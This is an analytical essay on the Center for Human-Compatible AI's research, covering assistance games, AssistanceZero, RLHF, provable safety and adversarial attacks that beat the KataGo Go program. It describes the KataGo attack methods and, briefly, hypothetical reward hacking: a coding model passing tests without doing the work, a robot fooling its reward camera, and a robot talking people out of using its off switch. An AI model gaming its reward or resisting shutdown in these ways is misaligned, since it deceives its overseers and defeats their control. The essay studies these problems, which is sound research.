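CHAI's plan required companies to change how they build AI, and graduates who work at those companies can help with this in ways that publishing papers cannot. Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, according to *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*, a profile on FAR.AI's website. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, and report that it now concentrates more on getting its work into production. They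 also have the impression that it changed how the field thinks about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this is weak evidence of the team's wider influence and bears less directly on CHAI's plan than the production work does.

Dragan has also gone to Google DeepMind. *Anca Dragan*, another FAR.AI profile, lists her as its director of AI safety and alignment, alongside her post at Berkeley. CHAI's biography of her mentions only Berkeley. Turner and Scott Emmons, a former PhD student of Russell's, work at Google DeepMind too. Including Dennis, at least five people from CHAI are now at the company, which is one of the few building the most advanced AI, and two of them are in charge of safety work.

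The case against these moves is that companies want the same skills for other purposes. Dennis researches how to automatically create difficult environments that train AI agents efficiently and help them cope with unfamiliar situations. This could make an agent more reliable, but it could also just make it more capable. Safety work can also help a company commercially, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask.

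Companies see researchers as part of their competition with each other. *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* (Roy, Love and Metz) described his move in June 2026 as a setback for Google in the AI race. Universities lose something too, since a professor with a second job presumably has less time for students. In 2020, CHAI's progress report quoted a related warning from the biochemist Paul Berg that scientists and the public must agree on regulation before corporate scientists dominate research.

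How much either effect matters depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired. If OpenAI can easily find another good engineer, a CHAI graduate in a general research job adds little to the race. The same reasoning applies to safety jobs, but good substitutes were probably harder to find there, at least in 2020, when Shah accepted DeepMind's offer. Few people had trained in the subject by then, so his move looks like a gain for safety. The case is much less clear for graduates whose jobs have no obvious connection to safety.

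Even a safety director has limited power, because other executives also decide what a company builds and when to release it. CHAI's alumni may be able to make Google's existing approach safer without persuading the company to adopt a different one.

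## Have assistance games been turned into working AI systems?

CHAI's alumni can bring its ideas into companies only if the ideas work in real products. Russell thought other researchers would need practical evidence. In the 2020 report, he named five kinds of product that might supply it, perhaps with help from industry: recommender systems, personal digital assistants, personal robots, personal financial advisers, and interactive design tools for work such as architecture.

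No company appears to sell any of the five as an assistance game. The most advanced demonstration is an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it appeared in 2025, companies were already training their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a simpler way of learning from people.

### What came of the five targets

CHAI did a lot of work on recommender systems, but mostly on the ones companies already had. In the 2023 report, Russell listed a paper that estimated how much a recommender shifts its users' preferences and penalized the recommender for those shifts. Another paper examined the emotional and political effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. Jonathan Stray, a CHAI scientist, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing that platforms should be liable if they contribute to harm, whatever type of algorithm they use.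 This research is useful, but none of it has produced a working recommender that replaced a standard one. An outside laboratory would struggle to build one because the platforms control access to the users and the data.

Robotics research has stayed closer to the original theory, but the tasks are still small. In July 2026 Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac, the CHAI alumnus at Princeton, tested the method in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* on a simple block-building task. They found a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly, but noted that in general a robot cannot compute the best strategy while it is working.

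The 2023 report lists no publications on financial advisers or design tools. The remaining target, digital assistants, became by far the most important once chatbots were a mass product.

### Why the early experiments stayed small

Lawrence Chan's experience after he came to CHAI as an intern in 2017 shows why progress was slow. The original game assumes that people know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied someone who is still learning what they like, such as a person who has never tasted durian. At each step the human suggests one of several options, the robot chooses that option or another, and the human sees how good the chosen option was. Chan and his colleagues proved that a robot that ignores the human's learning can stop her from ever discovering what she likes.

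The hard part was computing what the robot should do. In the original game, the robot needs a probability for each thing the human might want. In Chan's version, it needs one for each set of beliefs the human might currently hold about her own wants, and there are far more of these. The usual software tracked such beliefs explicitly and could not handle so many, so Chan trained a neural network with a memory by trial and error in simulation. This worked only on very simple problems. Reviewers at a leading conference rejected the first version of the paper, partly because its practical lesson was unclear to them.

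Chan wrote in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that nobody in AI safety had really built on the work. Chan thought assistance games had been "just too hard to directly apply to large models" and had not been very fruitful as theory either. A second post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, adds that the paper would have been much stronger with even a simple application to real human data. The criticism fits most of the early work on assistance games, though authors can be too hard on their first papers.

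### An assistant that builds houses

*AssistanceZero*, which Russell and Dragan wrote with others, aimed to show that much larger games were solvable. Open Philanthropy's funding for CHAI helped pay for the work.

In their game, a person and an assistant share a Minecraft world 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Only the person can see the blueprint of a house. Both can move around, place blocks and break them. They jointly gain a point for each block placed or broken that brings the building closer to the blueprint, and lose a point for each one that takes it further away. The blueprint represents θ, the hidden preferences in the formal game.

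There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, so no program could consider them one by one. But houses have structure, so an assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. It can also do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing very little about the house.

The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant was no help. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The score also depended on what the human did, which made it hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped.

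Scoring the assistant only on its own blocks, along with some other changes, raised the share of the house it built to about 7%. But this is no longer an assistance game, because the two players are scored differently. The researchers warned that it could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from building so it can do the work itself.

The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. A building assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which house she wants, so it has to predict both.

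A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each location in the blueprint
- the probability of each action the human might take next
- a first guess at which actions the assistant should consider
- an estimate of the points still to come

The program then simulates possible futures. It tries an action for the assistant, draws a likely human action from the second output, and uses the first output to estimate how many points the two actions would earn. It repeats this many times and favors the actions that lead to good results. During training, the researchers can check the network's predictions against the real blueprint and the human's real actions, and adjust the network to make it more accurate. They also train the network's first guesses to match the actions the search settled on.

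In tests on houses it had not seen before, the assistant built 27% of the structure. The simulated human needed 158 block actions, down from 200 when working alone, and the pair finished 80% of the house, up from 71%. Turning off the search after training made no difference to the results, so the network had learned to choose good actions without it.

### Simulated people and real people

Training took far more practice than real people could provide, so the researchers built eight simulated humans, some of them from recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. Two simply tried to score as many points as possible. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and assistants trained with them did worst. This is practical support for the complaint that CHAI's theory often assumes people are more rational than they are.

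Models that only imitated the recordings, by contrast, predicted individual actions well, but their small errors built up over time. After 10 minutes, the most accurate of these models had finished 41% of a house, while real people had finished 80%. Combining imitation with some planning worked best, raising the figure to 75%.

They then used this simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with simplified versions of the methods companies use. The "pretrained" assistant was trained to predict what a human builder would do next and acted when it was confident, much like software that completes a programmer's code. The "fine-tuned" assistant was also trained to copy an expert human helper.

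| Assistant | Block actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They did not know which helper they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove the others.

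This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work at a larger scale, but it is weaker evidence that they outperform the methods behind chatbots. The researchers presented assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but did not compare the two directly, explaining that raters would struggle to judge single actions in Minecraft, such as whether moving left is better than moving up. The fine-tuned assistant was also a weak stand-in for a commercial one because it had only nine sessions of expert help to copy.

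The experiment also did not test safety. The assistant had no off switch to resist. Its training and test houses came from the same collection, so its starting beliefs were roughly right, and the experiment did not address Carey's objection about what happens when those beliefs are badly wrong.

### How RLHF works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made RLHF work on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had. Their method has four steps, which run repeatedly and partly at the same time:

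1. An agent acts in a simulated environment, and the system records clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better.
3. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to get the highest predicted score.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If the predictor gives two clips total scores of a and b, the rule says that a person will choose the first with probability

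e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses the higher-scored option is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to about 71%. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Writing down a reward for a good backflip is hard, but people can easily recognize one. This made the method attractive, and it is also why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits chatbots. A company first trains a model to predict text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then asks people to compare its answers. The company trains a reward predictor on those comparisons, usually freezes the predictor, and trains the chatbot to score well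 on it.

### How RLHF differs from an assistance game

RLHF and assistance games both use human behavior as evidence about a goal that nobody has written down. RLHF therefore partly departs from the standard model, in which designers specify the objective themselves. But once the company freezes the predictor of human preferences, the chatbot is optimizing a fixed objective again. If the predictor is wrong about something, more optimization can make the result worse, which is Russell's original complaint about the standard model.

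*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Russell and eight others, compares systems that first learn a reward and then act on it with systems that do both together. It argues for the second kind, which can choose an action partly to learn from the human's response.

This matters when a request is ambiguous. Suppose it has two equally likely meanings, and an answer scores 1 if it fits the intended one and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. If asking the user subtracts 0.1, asking and then answering correctly scores 0.9. An assistance game scores the whole conversation, so the machine asks. In RLHF, raters often compare only the next message, and they may well prefer a plausible guess to a question. According to *AssistanceZero*, this discourages chatbots from asking for clarification.

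The 2017 system tracked its uncertainty crudely, by training several reward predictors and collecting human feedback on clips where the predictors disagreed. But the agent maximized the average of their scores, so it had no particular incentive to act cautiously when they disagreed.

RLHF also differs from assistance games in what it rewards. It rewards answers that look good to a rater, who can be fooled. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the human really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling her. This is an advantage in theory, but somebody has to supply the true score during training. The simulator can do this in Minecraft because it has the blueprint, but there is no equivalent for what a chatbot's users want.

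### Did CHAI inspire RLHF?

This is plausible because the first assistance-game paper came out a year before the RLHF paper. Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their work could be seen as a specific instance of CHAI's framework in which the human can only state preferences. They cited Russell among the people worried about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

But the 2017 paper says its method follows "the same basic approach" as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that its way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012). All three came out before CHAI opened. The 2017 paper therefore shows that RLHF and assistance games are related, but not that one led to the other.

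Christiano's later comments support the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that much past alignment work dealt with parts of the problem that RLHF solves, and was needed only if RLHF required too much human data. He did not name CHAI, so he may have had other work in mind. He also thought it increasingly likely that people would have developed RLHF anyway.

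RLHF's success supports part of CHAI's theory of change. Russell had expected industry to adopt a new approach if it led to better systems, and companies did adopt a method of learning what people want. How much it improved their products is disputed. One commenter in the same discussion credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, while Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Either way, companies chose the version that was easier to use. Chan's post-mortem called RLHF "much cruder" than CHAI's proposal, with no human acting alongside the machine and no explicit account of people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

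### Assistance games for language models

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for training chatbots this way. Each message would count as an action. The researchers would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done, then show one to a language model playing the user but not to the assistant. Another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

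The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and would gain nothing by convincing the simulated user that a bad answer was good. But it might still gain by convincing the judge. The proposal makes the assistant uncertain about the task but relies on the judge to score the result correctly, so some of the problem of specifying the objective becomes a problem of designing the judge.

Other researchers have since tried much of this approach. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites several projects that train assistants over whole conversations with simulated users. In one, a separate language model scored each conversation, and assistants did better when the simulator was trained on real chat logs than when researchers simply prompted a model to play a user.

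As in Minecraft, the weak point is the simulated human. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing model may learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations and then fail with real people. A chatbot user is much harder to simulate than a Minecraft house builder, because the user can write anything while the builder can do only a few kinds of thing at each step.

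The clearest application so far is REVOIR, which helps an existing language model decide whether to ask the user a question, without further training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the system. In one version, it generates five guesses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how the user might answer a question and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

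REVOIR was tested on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. When it had other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

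In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, it asked users less and relied more on their corrections when they could correct a wrong answer, because mistakes were then easy to fix. This is sensible for trivia, but for an action that nobody can undo, the calculation would have to treat a mistake as much worse.

These are good results, but language models played all the users, and REVOIR plans only one question ahead. It also relies on the underlying model to infer what people mean and judge how good a result is, so it probably shares that model's weaknesses. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier criticized the assumption that people have simple, fixed preferences. REVOIR suggests that assistance games may be most useful as an addition to models that companies have trained by other means.

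The full approach also has theoretical limits. The learning methods in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* can guarantee only about 63% of the value of the best joint strategy, and guaranteeing more is computationally intractable. Real problems may be easier than the worst case, as building houses in Minecraft was. But the time these methods need grows with the number of possible situations and actions, which is enormous in conversation.

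Some of CHAI's founders have looked for ways to help people without working out their goals. Inferring a goal is hard when there are many possibilities, so *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020), which Abbeel and Dragan co-wrote, proposed an assistant that increases a person's ability to control their surroundings, whatever they want to do. Dragan also worked on a later version of this approach, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024).

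*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding. The assistant writes the routine parts of a program and stops when the programmer has an important choice to make. This avoids interrupting people with questions and could keep them in control without a model of their preferences. But people do not always want more control, and the approach drops the part of CHAI's new model in which the machine learns what people prefer.

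### Do today's chatbots already do enough?

Companies now write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganized the spec around five values in October 2026. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Within limits that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight, OpenAI wants models to serve what people value and to treat people's instructions as usually the clearest signal of it.

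This is close to CHAI's idea that human behavior is evidence of human preferences. It means that a leading company no longer describes a good assistant as one that simply carries out the objective it is given. But a written aim doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from CHAI, or that its models work that way.

Russell worried about machines that take a badly worded goal literally, but modern language models are usually good at understanding what people mean, so someone could reasonably conclude that assistance games are unnecessary. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Model Spec, agrees that the models are good at this and that it helps, but doubts that it solves the long-term problem.

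Some evidence suggests that they are still not good enough. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked very few questions about ambiguous requests, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of checking that it had understood the request. Other small models showed similar patterns. Larger models may do better, and it is fairly easy to train models to ask more questions.

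The more serious objection is that a system can infer what a user wants without being uncertain about its own objective. Suppose a company trains a coding model by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. The model may learn to clarify which feature the user wants without becoming uncertain whether passing the tests is what matters. If it finds a way to pass them without doing the work, the training rewards that too. In this respect it is still a standard-model system, however well it infers what people want.

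Assistance games only partly avoid this problem because, as *The Specification Trap* points out, their model of human preferences is still fixed. The Minecraft assistant was uncertain about the blueprint, but it could not represent the possibility that the person didn't want a house.

The training method also doesn't guarantee what a model learns. Russell wrote in 2023 that a trained neural network performs its task "according to unknown principles". A chatbot trained with RLHF might defer to people reliably even if one trained in an assistance game doesn't. Nobody appears to have published the most useful test, which would be to train the same language model both ways and compare how the two versions behave with real users, including on tasks where the users change their minds or want the model to stop.

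## How did the center's account of its purpose change?

CHAI has stated its goal in nearly the same words for years. In January 2026, CHAI still described it on its website as developing the "conceptual and technical wherewithal" to reorient AI research toward provably beneficial systems. The 2022 and 2023 progress reports contain almost the same sentence, and CHAI used the main phrase from it as early as 2017 to describe its first workshop. Meanwhile, companies built the most capable AI by other methods, and CHAI's researchers took up subjects that had little part in its launch, though the stated goal was broad enough to cover them all.

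At least some of this repetition exists because nobody updated the text, not because the center reconsidered it and still agreed. When Russell reused the 2020 report's opening pages in 2022, he left in the old staff count and two references to a section on future plans that the newer report does not have. In January 2026, the center's website still showed the logo of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that closed in 2024.

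The 2020 and 2023 reports are better evidence of what the center thought, because Russell and his staff wrote a new explanation for each. The center's launch in August 2016, which CHAI announced with a link to a Berkeley News article, provides a third point of comparison. Russell said then that machines take their objectives literally. A robot told to clean the bath might wipe it with a white dress, because nobody had told it that a clean dress matters more than a clean bath. He wanted robots to learn what people value by watching them and reading what they write. He also said that keeping very capable AI under human control would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions".

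### From one person and one machine to many

Russell acknowledged at the launch that people differ in their values, but the center's first theory modeled one human and one robot. In 2020 he wrote that this model could also represent humanity and its machines, "each construed monolithically", and that treating them as many separate people and systems raised further problems.

Suppose two shipping companies each have an AI assistant that serves its managers perfectly, asks when it is unsure and accepts being switched off. Each assistant may still recommend thinner safety margins to win business from the other company. Both companies could then have more accidents than either wanted, even though each assistant behaved exactly as an assistance game requires.

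CHAI's most thorough treatment of such problems was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, finished in June 2020. They examined 29 research directions, sorted by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems receive them. Only 12 concern one person and one system, while the other 17 involve several people, several systems or both. Within these groups, they distinguished between understanding what a system will do, telling it what to do, and keeping the ability to stop or change it.

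Critch and Krueger also argued that AI could threaten human survival without being superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a person. Their test was whether it was "prepotent", which roughly means that releasing it would change the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Russell thought prepotent AI was likely to arrive before superintelligence. Critch and Krueger thought several conditions could make a catastrophe more likely, including unsafe races between developers, machines displacing people from the economy, and people growing too dependent on machines. Making each machine unsure of its user's preferences would do little about any of these.

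In the 2020 progress report, Russell took up Critch and Krueger's concern about interactions between independent AI systems. He called such interactions a major, understudied category of risk and wrote that they would form a significant part of CHAI's future research. Critch and Krueger did not necessarily speak for the whole center, and they did not rank the 29 directions or argue that extinction was likely.

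The center already had a few results to build on. Critch had proved that two programs with limited computing power can cooperate if each can read the other's code. This is difficult because each will cooperate only if it can establish that the other will, which depends on what the other can establish about it, and so on without end. Critch showed that this regress can still lead to mutual trust. To make the idea practical, Russell suggested building on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it has some property, and the recipient checks the proof before relying on the program.

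By 2023, cooperation among several agents, human or artificial, was one of the center's main research headings. None of the headings mentioned how a machine should choose between people who want incompatible things, though that question had been a large part of the 2020 plans.

### Harms that had already arrived

In 2020 Russell quoted his own book's statement that AI matters "because it is the dominant technology of the future" and added that "we are already in over our heads". As evidence, he cited the systems that choose what half the world's population reads and watches each day.

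In April 2021 Jonathan Stray, who had degrees in computer science and journalism, came to CHAI as a visiting scholar to work on recommender systems, and he later joined full-time. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023*, Russell (2023) gave these systems their own research heading and wrote that they were "already causing preventable harms".

This work fits a mission about future machines if its lessons carry over to them. Critch and Krueger thought some would. They held that the AI of 2020 posed no existential risk, but that solving its safety problems could help with more powerful systems later. They also warned that a method that works today but fails on stronger AI could create a false sense of security. A better news feed is useful even if the method behind it wouldn't work on superhuman machines, but in that case it isn't evidence about how to control them.

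Thinking about recommenders also exposed a weakness in CHAI's remedy. In 2020 Russell conceded that "Version 0" of the new model assumes people's preferences are stable, and that this could produce machines that "freely modify human preferences". Making a machine uncertain about preferences also changes only the algorithm, while Russell wrote that many of AI's real harms come from a combined failure of the algorithm and the social setting in which people use it.

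The center added these concerns to its original one. The mission statement on its website in 2026 is still about machines more capable than humans, and does not mention recommender systems or any other present harm.

### Assistance games become one subject among five

The 2020 report centered on the assistance game. Russell wrote that CHAI had formally shown that "many settings explored by other AI safety research groups" fit within it. He described inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted, as a version of the assistance game. The plans for future research also began with the basic theory of assistance games, including how a machine should act when it is much less or much more capable than the person it is helping.

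In 2023 Russell sorted the year's publications under five headings: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness (whether a system holds up against deliberate attack), cooperation among multiple agents, and social impacts. He listed assistance games first, but summarized them as the study of how AI can best learn from human instruction, "especially imperfect human instructions". This description would also cover RLHF and many other methods that don't involve assistance games. None of the publications listed in the report has the phrase "assistance game" in its title.

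This list covers only one year, and CHAI had not abandoned assistance games. Some of its most ambitious work on them came later, including the Minecraft assistant and the studies of what happens when human and machine know different things. But the 2023 headings show that the center had several ways to be useful. Its work on recommenders or on attacking AI systems could be valuable even if assistance games never became practical. That work was less closely tied to the original plan, however, since finding flaws in existing systems does not make the new model any easier to build.

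What connected the five subjects in 2023, according to Russell, was the attempt to create "provably safe and beneficial AI".

### What would a proof have to cover?

That phrase looks like the old one with a word added, but it refers to a different kind of proof.

CHAI's early theorems describe how an idealized agent, one that plays an assistance game perfectly, will behave. The off-switch theorem, for example, shows that such an agent will wait for a rational human's decision. The proof doesn't involve building a machine, so it is not evidence that any particular program will wait. A real program may only approximate the ideal agent, start with the wrong beliefs or contain a bug.

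Russell discussed part of this gap in 2020. Theorists usually treat an agent as separate from its environment, the way a chess player is separate from the board. A real computer is part of the world it acts on, so outside events can alter its calculations, and it can interfere with its own sensors. A cleaning robot that gets its reward from a camera could earn a perfect score by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens. Russell wrote that a theory of provably beneficial AI with "meaningful formal guarantees" would need a better account of agents that are part of their environment, and he hoped to work on it with MIRI.

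In 2023 Russell wrote that people must be able to prove that an engineered system will work in "both expected and unexpected situations", and that it is not enough for the system to seem to work. He thought large language models had made this more important, because engineers do not design them in the traditional sense. They train a network until it performs well, so they have no design from which to predict what it will do next.

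CHAI's off-switch theorem is about the robot's motives. An engineer might instead prove that pressing the switch cuts power to the motors within a tenth of a second, whatever the robot's software is doing. That proof would hold even if the robot had a badly wrong objective, because it doesn't depend on the robot's preferences. This approach is close to the separate shutdown module that Carey wanted. But the robot could still talk people out of pressing the switch, which the robot in CHAI's theorem has no motive to do.

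The added word "safe" makes the engineer's task more manageable. Proving that a system is beneficial requires establishing what people want, but stating a few things it must never do may be enough to prove that it is safe in some particular respect.

CHAI gave this aim more prominence in 2023, but the aim was older. Russell demanded cast-iron proofs when the center launched, and in 2020 he hoped that better theory would help people build AI from parts with clear meanings. In October 2022, the center held a workshop on the subject in Berkeley, where people from philosophy, law, health care and defense joined the technical researchers to work on a research agenda for "verifiable, well-founded AI systems".

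The organizers divided the problem in two. An online workshop that began in September covered ethics, human-centered design and governance, or roughly what AI systems ought to do. The Berkeley group worked on how to build systems that would do it. Connecting the two requires turning an aim such as "treat patients fairly" into a statement precise enough for a mathematician to use, which may be the hardest part.

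### Beating a superhuman Go program

Russell's most vivid example of a system that only seemed to work came from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Five of the 11 authors, including Russell, were at Berkeley.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but could not read the network's internal settings. The first version learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead.

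The researchers then blocked this trick with a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. They trained a new adversary against this version and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and KataGo fails to detect that the whole ring is about to be captured.

KataGo normally searches ahead before it moves, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The adversary was still bad at Go and lost even to amateurs.

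In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first, already in use by KataGo's developer, was to add handmade examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The second was to put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. The third was to build a strong Go program on a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. The table gives results for the first two. For comparison, about 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

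| Defense | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade examples, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Handmade examples, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Handmade examples, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

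The defenses worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on, and new attackers generally won less often when KataGo searched further. But the newly trained attacker that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the defender's computing. Such rings can take an enormous number of forms. Learning to handle some of them did not teach KataGo to handle the rest, although a beginner can learn the general idea in a few minutes.

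These results are stronger evidence that hidden flaws exist than that proof is the remedy. Go should be an easy case for proof, because the rules are exact and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. But Wang and colleagues noted that nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a Go program is, since the game has about 10^172 possible states.

The rule about passing is an example of a narrower guarantee. It ensures that KataGo cannot lose by passing too early, however clever its opponent. The guarantee held, but the attackers still beat KataGo using a different method.

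### Can anyone specify the real world well enough?

In May 2024 Russell and others set out a general plan for such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to *Stuart Russell*, a profile on FAR.AI's website, the approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
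- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The guarantee is quantitative, so it can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

Suppose a factory robot must never hit anyone while it is moving. Its sensors detect a person one meter away, and it stops within 0.3 seconds. The arm moves at no more than 1 meter per second, so it travels at most 0.3 meters before stopping. If people walk at no more than 2 meters per second, a person covers at most 0.6 meters in that time. That leaves at least 10 centimeters between them, so the robot meets the specification.

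If someone runs toward the arm at 3 meters per second, the runner covers up to 0.9 meters and the arm up to 0.3, a total of 1.2 meters. They start only one meter apart, so the arm may hit the runner. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a factory where nobody runs.

Critics object that the real world will always differ from the model in some way like this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example from computer hardware in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attackers have found ways to change a piece of computer memory without writing to it, because physical transistors do not behave exactly like their mathematical models. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can prove in real life that things will go well, and that trying to would probably not be worth it anyway. They think superintelligence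 built with current methods would be extremely dangerous by default, so they see no need to argue about small risks that are hard to rule out.

The difficulty is greater for a chatbot than for a robot arm. A specification that forbids manipulating people would need a formal definition of manipulation, and the world model would have to predict how a person will react to a sentence.

Supporters of formal proof reply that nobody has to model everything. For example, engineers could put a gatekeeper between an AI system and a machine that makes DNA, and prove that the gatekeeper lets through only approved sequences, without understanding the AI at all. This is a good answer for dangers that have to pass through a few known points. But biologists still have to know which sequences are safe, and the gatekeeper doesn't prevent the AI system from causing harm by another route.

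Another reply is that AI can do most of the work of verification. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that a person write a formal specification and an AI system write both the program and a proof that the program meets it. The person needs to trust only a small proof checker, even if the program and the proof are too long for anyone to read. That makes verification much easier, and it should keep getting easier as AI improves at mathematics. But the proof gives no protection if the specification is wrong. AI systems could also help write specifications by translating textbooks and engineering documents into formal models, though someone would have to check that the translations were faithful and the sources correct.

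The plan is also in tension with CHAI's original argument. Russell had argued that a clever system will find the gaps in a set of prohibitions, and a safety specification is largely that. Proof closes some of the gaps, since a system cannot find a loophole among behaviors that the verifier has covered. But the system can still cause harm that the specification omits or the world model fails to predict. Assistance games therefore seem better suited to goals that nobody can fully state, and verified limits to a few outcomes that almost everyone wants to prevent.

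By September 2026 Russell was describing his standard in more familiar terms. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argued that companies should have to demonstrate that a system has "the necessary safety properties" before releasing it, as they do with aircraft and medicines. Regulators approve medicines based on trial results, a much easier standard to meet than cast-iron proof that they will never hurt anyone. The comparison leaves open how much of the demonstration would have to be mathematical.

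### Russell looks back in November 2026

Russell gave a fuller account of his own thinking in *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The interviewer asked whether he regretted not putting safety and ethics at the foundation of his textbook by 2010, and Russell suggested an earlier date, 1994, the year of the first edition. That edition presented AI as the design of intelligent agents and showed how earlier work on search, games and robotics fit the idea. He said he had failed to notice the problem with what he now calls the standard model, in which a machine maximizes one measure of performance. He said this works well for finding the shortest route or winning a game, but not in the real world.

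The first edition already contained a hint of this, he said, in its example of an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. A robot scored on how much dirt it collects can do well by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. He also recalled that nobody had mentioned ethics in any course during his doctorate. Computer scientists had probably assumed that a program on a screen could not kill or imprison anyone, but that stopped being true once courts began using programs to help decide who should be in prison.

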